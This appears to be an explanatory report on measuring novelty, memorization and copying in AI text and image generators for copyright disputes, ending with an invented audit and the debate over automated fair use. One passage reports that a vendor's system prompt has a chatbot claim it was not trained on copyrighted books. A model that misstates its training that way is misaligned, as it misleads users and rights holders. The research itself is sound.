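*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) illustrates the calculation with the letters of "lloyd". Suppose the training data contains only "hello world". One of the five letters (y) is new, as are two of the four pairs, two of the three triples and both runs of four. Novelty rises from 20% to 100% as the sequence length n goes from 1 to 4, so a novelty figure is hard to interpret without knowing n.

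The same paper proposes a second measure. For each position, it gives the length of the longest run ending there that also appears in the training data. For "lloyd" these lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1. Their average is 1.4, and their maximum, the length of the longest copied run, is 3. The maximum is usually more useful in a copyright dispute. If a 1,000-word story contains one copied paragraph of 100 words and everything else is new, about 90% of its five-word runs are new, but the maximum is 100.

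Neither number accounts well for rewording. The 100-word passage with every tenth word changed would probably score about 50% novel for five-word runs and 100% for ten-word runs. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) make the same objection to RAVEN in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, because RAVEN would count a model that paraphrased a protected book as novel.

### Adding quality to novelty

New wording can also be bad. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid 26 professional writers to read short passages closely. In the main study, half the passages came from fiction in *The New Yorker*, and two OLMo models wrote the other half from summaries of those stories. The writers judged whether each highlighted expression made sense, fitted its context and was original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. Saakyan and colleagues compared the 8,618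 judgments with how improbable each expression was, given the phrases in the models' training data.

Among the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, about 91% of the judgments were not "creative". That figure is high partly because creative expressions are rare, and the writers rated only about 7% of all the expressions as original. An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty almost doubled the odds that a writer would find an expression creative. It is more worrying that about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which is made of very ordinary phrases. By contrast, GPT-5 described someone praying "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which scored high for n-gram novelty but didn't fit its passage.

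Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, build quality into the score:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality ÷ (originality + quality)

Novelty is the harmonic mean of originality and quality, so it is low if either is low. Originality is the share of n-grams that are new, and quality is GPT-4o's rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Gibberish with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.05 scores about 0.1, and a perfectly recited poem scores 0.

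Researchers gave OLMo and Pythia models 250 prompts for each of three tasks: completing a story, writing a line of poetry and solving a practical problem with everyday objects. On a score combining originality and quality, models without instruction training mostly did worse than the human-written answers. The instruction-trained OLMo beat the human answers on poetry, where 71% of its five-word runs were new, compared with 36% of theirs, at almost the same quality. It did worse than them on the practical problems. Raising the temperature, which makes a model pick unlikely words more often, kept increasing originality, but beyond some point quality fell so much that the combined score fell too.

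GPT-4o's ratings are only a rough guide to quality, since their correlation with human ratings is 0.53 to 0.62. Under copyright law, a poem that copies nothing is lawful even if it's clumsy, so for legal purposes it's better to report originality and quality separately.

### Comparing two sets of works

Mukherjee and Chang compare whole collections instead of individual works. Their test uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are:

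1. Convert every work in both sets into an embedding.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair, on a scale where identical embeddings score 1 and very different ones score close to 0.
3. Combine the averages: MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.
4. Mix the two sets together, deal the works into two random groups of the original sizes, and calculate MMD² again. Do this 500 times.
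5. Calculate the p-value: (1 + number of random deals that score at least as high as the real sets) ÷ 501.

If the average similarity is 0.6 within one set, 0.7 within the other and 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.5. If both sets come from the same source, all three averages should be about equal and MMD² close to zero. The random deals show how far from zero MMD² might get by chance.

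The test needs few samples. It detected a difference 95% of the time at the 1% significance level with 5 or 6 images per group for handwritten digits, and with 7 to 15 abstracts per group for patents from different technical fields. Mukherjee and Chang also compared human paintings in ten styles with pictures from two image generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion, and found that 6 to 10 images per group were enough. Human evaluators in an earlier study had distinguished AI pictures from human art with only about 58% accuracy, but the test found a significant difference in every style.

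The differences were also large. Within styles, the average MMD² between human art and Stable Diffusion's pictures was 0.837, far more than the 0.027 between Impressionism and Realism and close to the 0.859 between Art Nouveau and Japanese ukiyo-e prints. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the generators mainly blend what they have learned. They argue that if a model only repeated its training data, its output would be statistically indistinguishable from human art.

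### What a detectable difference proves

This conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a model copies a random human painting 5% of the time and otherwise produces odd pictures that look like nothing in the training data. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that the test would miss copying as rare as this, and they recommend a separate search for copies. But their formula implies that it can also miss very frequent copying. If the similarity scale stays fixed and the copies are a fair sample of the human art, then

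MMD² with copying = (1 − share copied)² × MMD² without copying

If the score starts at 0.837, copying 5% of the time lowers it only to 0.755. Copying half the time lowers it to 0.21, and copying 80% of the time lowers it to 0.033, which is still more than the distance between Impressionism and Realism. With enough images, the test would detect a difference even at 80%, so it can't rule out that a model mostly copies.

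A model that only copied could also pass if it copied some works much more often than others. For example, if it printed the same fifty paintings repeatedly, its output would differ from human art as a whole. Such uneven copying is realistic, since *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that image generators tend to memorize the most typical pictures.

The test can also make the opposite error, mistaking generalization for copying, which is just as serious. A model that had learned exactly how the Impressionists painted, and produced new pictures with the same variety, would match the human distribution. The test would find no difference, and by Mukherjee and Chang's reasoning this ideal generalizer would appear to be copying. Their experiment with Monet's water lilies may show this problem. The FLUX generator's imitations scored 0.545, and those from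 a version tuned for artistic style scored 0.501. The lower score may only mean that the tuned version imitates Monet better, which isn't the same as copying his paintings.

Marion and Wu observed something similar while training image generators on up to 16,384 small pictures. They used two other measures of distance between sets of images, and compared the generated pictures with both the training pictures and unseen ones. On each measure, the two distances stayed almost equal throughout, even as the model went from making new pictures to copying. Geometry explains this, because if the training and unseen pictures are close together as sets, any set close to one must also be close to the other. The same reasoning applies to MMD.

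Mukherjee and Chang emphasize the combination of two results: the pictures differ statistically from human art, but people can hardly tell the difference. The second result rules out noise, which would also differ statistically but wouldn't fool anyone. It doesn't rule out copying, because copies of human paintings would fool people too.

The difference Mukherjee and Chang detected may have more mundane causes. Some of the Latent Diffusion pictures contained the words "Renaissance Art Style". The newest generators, which differed most from human art when all the styles were pooled, tend to produce pictures that look like photographs or 3D renders. A generator that produced a stock photograph from its training data when prompted for a painting would score as very distinctive. Mukherjee and Chang's test couldn't detect such copying because they didn't have the generators' training data and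 used the human paintings as a stand-in.

Their separate search for copies has the same limitation. It compared 2,500 pictures from each generator with 2,500 human paintings and found no real copies. But Stable Diffusion trained on more than two billion images, so even if all those paintings were among them, the search covered about one training image in 800,000.

### Comparing models trained on different data

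Comparing models with each other is a better way to use whole distributions. If two models trained on separate samples of the same kind of picture produce much the same output, neither can depend much on its particular training set. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, measure this dependence with model information, which is how much you can learn from one generated picture about which model, and so which training set, it came from. Like the counterfactual tests, it depends on how the output changes when the training data changes.

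The researchers trained four models at each of many combinations of model size and dataset size, using between 10 and 100,000 pictures from the ImageNet collection. With few pictures, the models copied their training data, and model information was close to its maximum. It then fell gradually over more than a tenfold increase in dataset size, and after that roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training pictures, until it reached a floor partly due to randomness in training. Larger models needed more pictures to stop copying. The first new pictures were blurred, and they became more realistic as the dataset grew further.

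Low model information also limits how much a model can copy. On average,

share of copies ≤ share expected by chance + √(I ÷ 2)

where I is the model information in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the chance share is how often models trained on other samples would produce the same pictures. If I is 0.02, the square root is 0.1, so the formula guarantees only that copying exceeds chance by no more than 10 percentage points. That would be far too much copying for most copyright owners, although the true figure could be much lower. The method also requires several models trained on separate datasets, so outsiders can't apply it to a single commercial model.

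### How much a model can store

A model trained on far more data than it can store must generalize to predict most of it. Morris and colleagues measured storage capacity by training small language models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns to generalize from, so any information a model stores about them is memorized. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so it held 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information.

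The amount memorized rose with the number of strings and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights could store about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 strings. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

They then trained models on web text with the duplicates removed. Models largely memorized small datasets. A model's predictions of unseen text got worse as the amount of data approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the data exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. A likely explanation is that a model with no room to store each text separately has to store what the texts have in common. Models trained on the smallest datasets could complete every training sequence from a 32-token prompt. Those trained on the largest completed training sequences hardly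 more often than unseen ones, so nearly all the apparent extraction was generalization.

Consider what this implies for a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, an example that Morris and colleagues mention. If the capacity figure holds at that size, the model can store

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

or about 0.002 bits per training token. It can't have memorized more than a tiny part of its training data. But suppose that a novel has 100,000 tokens and takes 4 bits per token to store. That comes to 400,000 bits, or 0.0014% of the model's capacity. There is room for thousands of novels, so a capacity argument is good evidence about the training data as a whole and almost no evidence about *Harry Potter*.

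Capacity is also only part of the explanation. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small models to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. In the same kind of test, these models stored only 0.785 bits per weight, so the figure of 3.6 doesn't apply to every model. Some had more than enough capacity to memorize every training example but generalized right away.

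Song and Ye measured how many passes through the data a model needed to learn division, and how many it needed to memorize an equal amount of random data. Small models learned division faster than they memorized the random data. Larger models memorize faster, so above a certain size they memorized the division examples first and learned the rule later, a pattern researchers call grokking. The size at which memorizing became faster than learning the rule roughly predicted where consistent grokking began, though with a systematic error.

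### When image generators start to copy

Timing matters for image generators too. For *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces. At many points during training, they had each model generate 10,000 faces. They counted a generated face as memorized if its nearest training photograph was less than a third as far away as its second nearest.

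In their standard model, the faces became about as good as they would get after roughly 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying started later, after about 300 steps for each photograph:

| Training photographs | Faces become good | Copying begins (at 300 steps per photograph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about 100,000 steps | about 310,000 steps |
| 4,096 | about 100,000 steps | about 1.2 million steps |
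| 16,384 | about 100,000 steps | about 4.9 million steps |

A developer who stops training between the two times gets good new faces, even from a model large enough to memorize the whole dataset. With fewer than about 330 photographs, there would be no such period. Larger datasets delayed copying even when Bonnaire and colleagues used all the photographs in every training step, which ruled out the explanation that models copy small datasets sooner because each photograph is repeated more often.

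These models had at most 16 million weights. Marion and Wu later used colour pictures and models with up to 201 million weights, and also found that more data delays memorization and that larger models begin memorizing sooner. They consider it largely settled that big image generators mostly don't copy because developers stop training long before copying would start. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, a model with 109 million weights was beginning to copy after 10,000 passes through its data, whereas one with 63 million reached that stage only by 125,000 passes.

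Stopping training early doesn't protect every picture equally. The near-identical copies that researchers extracted from Stable Diffusion came from a search of its most duplicated training images. An average over a dataset in which each face appears once poorly predicts how soon a model will memorize a picture that appears hundreds of times.

### A model or a single output

Most copyright disputes over output concern particular texts or pictures, but most of these measures describe a model or a way of training one.

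| Measure | What it describes | What it adds about one disputed output |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram novelty | One text, or the average of many | How much of the exact wording is new |
| Longest run found in the training data | One text | Whether it contains a long copied passage |
| Originality combined with quality | One text, or the average of many | Whether new wording is also competent |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Two collections of works | Nothing |
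| Model information | Models trained on different samples | Nothing |
| Storage capacity | A type of model | Nothing, although the bits memorized of one text can be estimated separately |
| Start of copying during training | A training run | At most, that copying was unlikely in general |

Measures of whole models are more relevant to whether training is fair use. Judge Alsup compared Claude to a reader who learns to write something different, and evidence that a model generalizes would support that comparison. Mukherjee and Chang also think their test could help decide remedies. They compare a distinctive model that occasionally copies to a printing press that occasionally produces a defective copy. For such a model, a court might award damages for the copied outputs rather than issue an order against the whole system.

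The distinction between occasional and systematic copying is sensible, but MMD is a poor way to draw it because it doesn't measure how often a model copies. Its value also depends on the embedding. Mukherjee and Chang report an average of 0.235 with one embedding and 0.047 with another for the same kind of comparison between human art and Stable Diffusion. A court choosing a remedy would learn more from a count of copies in a fair sample of outputs. If a single output contains a page of someone's novel, the originality of the model's other outputs doesn't affect whether that output is substantially similar to the novel.

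## Combining the measurements in an audit

Someone who has to assess a disputed output will usually need several of these measurements, because each covers only part of the legal question. The order matters, since an auditor who sees the results before deciding what counts as a copy can reach almost any conclusion. A full audit has seven steps:

1. State the question: which work, which right and which use of the output.
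2. Decide whether to test the weights, one output or ordinary use. Record the model version, prompts, decoding method, filters and web access, and set every threshold.
3. Search for sources, including near-duplicates.
4. Test any long match for memorization against matched controls.
5. Score the similarity of plot and character against works that can't have copied the source. If the output imitates a real person, do the same for voice or likeness.
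6. Measure novelty, and report quality separately.
7. Give the outputs and results to people who can judge purpose and market effect.

### Four invented outputs

The novel, outputs and numbers in this example are invented. *Low Water* is a 90,000-word novel, still in copyright, about Dora Pike, a ferry pilot with a glass hand who steals her passengers' memories. Its author complains about four outputs from a chatbot. The auditor has the model's weights, and the logs show that the chatbot didn't search the web.

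- **Passage:** A user typed one sentence from the novel, and the chatbot continued with the next 180 words exactly.
- **Review:** A user asked for a critical review. The chatbot wrote 900 words, which quote the same 180-word passage and argue that its lush prose hides a thin plot.
- **Pike story:** A user asked for a story about a ferry pilot. The chatbot wrote 1,000 words with a new plot, but the heroine is Dora Pike, glass hand and all.
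- **Ghost story:** A user asked for a ghost story set on a boat. The chatbot's 1,000 words share only stock phrases with the novel.

For the memorization test, the auditor compared the passage with 999 passages of the same length from novels published after the model's training. None scored as high. She also listed ten of Pike's distinctive traits before reading the outputs and looked for them in 99 boat stories that predate *Low Water*. None had more than two.

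| Measurement | Passage | Review | Pike story | Ghost story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run of words shared with the novel | 180 | 180 | 6 | 8 |
| Share of the output in runs of 37 words or more | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of the novel in those runs | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Memorization p-value | 0.001 | 0.001 | No long match to test | No long match to test |
| Pike's traits, out of ten | 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
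| Five-word runs not in the training data | 0% | 56% | 70% | 70% |

The passage and the review have the same p-value because the test concerns only the model and the 180 words, not what the chatbot did with them. Their legal positions are very different. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists criticism among its examples of fair-use purposes, and the review quotes the passage to attack it. Somebody still has to read the review, because the defence would be much weaker if it were one sentence of praise attached to a long extract. The passage on its own contains no commentary. Its best defence is that it makes up only 0.2% of the novel, but the magazine in *Harper & Row* lost over an even smaller share.

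The Pike story passes every test for copied text. Its longest match is shorter than the ghost story's, which contains the words "the hair on the back of her neck". The count of traits separates the two stories. The Pike story has eight, far more than any of the older stories, which gives a p-value of 0.01. This result doesn't prove infringement. People still have to decide whether Pike is distinctive enough for copyright to protect, whether the story is a parody, and whether it competes with sequels that the author might write or license. The ghost story needs no fair use defence, because it takes nothing that copyright protects.

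### The argument over a single score

The measurements in this table could be combined into one "transformativeness score", and some researchers have done something similar. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested ways to make a model forget books. They gave the model 100 tokens from a book, compared its continuation with the book's next 100 tokens, and treated less overlap in wording as greater transformativeness. For image generators, *Copyright-Aware Incentive Scheme for Generative Art Models Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines two kinds of similarity into a single "copyright loss".

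*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system. One model breaks a generated picture and a copyrighted one into elements such as composition and colour, and another removes the elements that copyright doesn't protect. Three copies of GPT-4o then score how similar the remaining elements are, from 0 to 1, read each other's reasons and revise their scores for up to five rounds. A final model decides on a single score, and the system classifies the generated picture as infringing if that score is above a threshold.

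Auditors have good reasons to combine the measurements into one number. A program can calculate it for millions of outputs that nobody has time to read. Customers can use it to compare two models, and developers can use it in training, where an optimizer needs a single quantity to raise or lower. Courts also have to combine everything into one verdict, so an auditor who refuses to do so leaves someone else to weigh the measurements.

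The review shows more copying than the Pike story on every measurement in the table. It has a longer match, more copied text, more of Pike's traits and fewer new runs of words. Any score that falls as copying rises will therefore rate the Pike story as more transformative, whatever weights the auditor chooses, but a court would probably find the review more transformative.

A single score could include purpose, since a current language model can easily tell a review from a story, but the auditor would have to invent the weights. If the review then scored 0.6, the novelist couldn't tell whether the auditor had found little copying or had found a lot and excused it. *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that finds relevant precedents among 209 fair use cases, taking account of each court's authority, and has Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash apply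 them to the four factors. This is much better than counting words, but it produces a structured analysis of the factors, which is closer to a profile than to a score, and turning that analysis into a number would still require invented weights.

For training, developers can use a narrower measure and describe accurately what it covers. They might penalize near-verbatim copying and set separate limits for copied fictional characters and for loss of quality. Besides measuring overlap, Dou and colleagues tested general language ability, and they stopped one series of experiments after six books because many of the methods had ruined the model by then. Customers comparing two models would also learn more from separate scores. In CopyBench, a filter removed nearly all the literal copying but left the copying of characters almost unchanged, and an average would have hidden that difference.

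Someone has to weigh the evidence to reach a verdict. A court can hear what the chatbot is for and who buys it, but an auditor who has only the outputs would have to guess.

### How audits go wrong

In the invented audit, an auditor hired by the developer could raise the minimum match to 200 words after seeing the results and report no copying. One hired by the novelist could lower it to five and count the ghost story as a copy. Running many tests and reporting only the most convenient result biases an audit in a similar way. Auditors should therefore choose thresholds on one set of examples and report results on another.

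The *CopyJudge* experiments show how misleading a favourable threshold can be. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each method its highest F1 score, which rises as a method catches more infringing pictures and raises fewer false alarms. On pictures of cartoon characters, half of them infringing, one rival method had an F1 score of 66.67% and an accuracy of 50%, the same as a program that flagged every picture.

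CopyJudge correctly classified about 92% of the cartoon pictures and 93% of the artworks, but there were only 60 of each, and the researchers had picked them by hand. On a set of 4,000 images, its accuracy was 75.67%. The published figures imply that only about 27% of those images counted as infringing, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 73% of the time. CopyJudge caught slightly under half of the infringing images. Images counted as infringing if people had rated the similarity at least 4 out of 5, so the labels don't reflect court rulings.

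Output filters can also mislead an auditor, because they hide memorized text without removing it from the model. With a filter on, the passage from *Low Water* might never have appeared. That result is the right one to report for what users receive, but an auditor making a claim about the weights has to test the model with the filter off. Filters and instructions may not always keep copied text from users either, since Dou and colleagues found that neither a filter against copied runs of words nor a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see) removed the risk of infringement. One system prompt they tried, written for a Databricks model, includes a statement that the model wasn't trained on copyrighted books, so asking a chatbot about its training data is not a reliable test.

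Unlearning changes the weights, but auditors can easily overestimate how much it removes. Scharrenberg and Sun cite research by Jia and colleagues showing that standard tests cover only the texts on the removal list. The model may still reproduce material it learned from related texts, such as fan fiction.

A measurement also becomes less trustworthy once developers train against it. Liu and colleagues used CopyJudge's scores and reasons to rewrite prompts that had produced copies of 200 training images. The average infringement score fell from 0.869 to 0.468, compared with 0.605 for an older method. But CopyJudge also graded the results, and only the new method had used its feedback. The rewritten prompts may have reduced copying, or they may have produced copies that CopyJudge fails to recognize. To tell which, an auditor needs a measure the developer has never used, and preferably some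 human judges.

Finally, the prompts may not represent what the audit is supposed to measure. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used a language model to make prompts more and more suggestive until the infringement score passed a set level. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the results don't measure how often ordinary users receive copies.

An auditor should report the results from ordinary prompts and from attacks separately. The sample of ordinary prompts also has to be large, because even if 1,000 of them produce no copies, the true rate of copying could still be as high as 0.3%.

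### The debate over automating fair use

Legal scholars had a similar argument about software that screens uploads. YouTube's Content ID compares each new video with digital fingerprints of works that copyright owners have submitted. If it finds a match, the owner can block the video or earn money from it. Yu (2020), in *Can Algorithms Promote Fair Use?*, quotes Nicolas Suzor's complaint that the system can't distinguish someone who shows a few minutes of a sports game to mock it from someone whose clip might cost the broadcaster revenue.

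Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Fair Use by Design*, argued that the remedy was to automate fair use as well. Google reported 558 million requests in 2015 to remove pages from its search results, far too many for people to assess. Another study had found that 7.3% of takedown requests raised a possible fair use defence. If the same share applied to Google's total, about 41 million requests that year would have raised one.

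Elkin-Koren thought software could estimate some of the factors from simple clues. A web address ending in ".edu" suggests an educational use, and advertisements suggest a commercial one. A program could also give a better score to anything that copied less than 10% of a work, and machine learning could find further patterns in past decisions. She accepted that transformative use would be harder to estimate, and proposed that people review the cases the software couldn't decide.

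One of her examples shows how crude a percentage rule can be. Sony Music had a 24-minute lecture on copyright law removed from YouTube because it included about 45 seconds of a song. The clip took up 3% of the lecture, but if the song lasted four minutes, the lecturer had used 19% of it. That would count against him under a 10% rule based on the original, although there is a strong argument that playing part of a song to teach copyright law is fair use.

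The best-known critic, Dan Burk, objects first in *Algorithmic Fair Use* (2019) that programmers would have to make legal choices nobody elected them to make, such as how much weight to give the percentage copied. With machine learning, programmers don't have to write the rules by hand, but a person still has to decide whether the correlations it finds mean anything. Burk mentions a famous analysis that found a strong correlation between the US stock market and butter production in Bangladesh. Fair use also changes over time, so a program trained on decisions before *Warhol* would now be too generous to works that add new expression but serve the same purpose.

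Burk worries most that people would come to treat the program's answer as the law. In 1976, publishers and educators agreed on guidelines for classroom photocopying, which allowed prose excerpts of up to 1,000 words or 10% of the work, whichever was less. Congress never enacted them, and teachers were probably entitled to copy more, but employers told staff to stay within the limits, and some courts relied on them. (Both the passage and the review from *Low Water* are well under 1,000 words.) Content ID has influenced video makers similarly. Burk quotes one who spent about a week uploading test clips to find out what the system detected, then chose the length, order and sound of his clips to avoid it, even where the law would have allowed more.

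Defenders of automated fair use reply that Burk compares it with a careful judge, when the real alternative is automated enforcement with no fair use at all. Geddes's *How Digital Platforms Sustain Technofeudalism* (2020) describes how such enforcement removes lawful videos and moves decisions from courts to companies. Yu argues for starting with the exceptions that software can recognize, leaving the rest to courts, and expanding the list as the technology improves. In a Jotwell review of a draft of Burk's essay, Christopher Sprigman pointed out that fair use today is flexible but inaccessible, because few people can afford a federal lawsuit. Rigid rules that are cheap to use might be no worse, depending on who writes them and whether users have a say in revising them.

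Part of Burk's case is weaker now that language models can recognize criticism and parody that Content ID would miss. His concern that people will adapt to the test applies at least as much to AI developers, who can train a model directly to pass it. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the law might protect developers who use strong technical safeguards. If such a law defined copying as a match of 50 tokens, developers would work to eliminate those matches but would have little reason to worry about Dora Pike.

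Elkin-Koren's combination of software and human review seems the most sensible way to run an audit. Software could clear the ghost story and send the other three outputs to human reviewers. Burk objects that catching both kinds of error would require people to check every decision, so the software would save nothing. That is true if the aim is to correct every mistake, but estimating the number of mistakes takes far less work. If reviewers checked 300 randomly chosen outputs that the software had cleared and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared outputs were mistakes.
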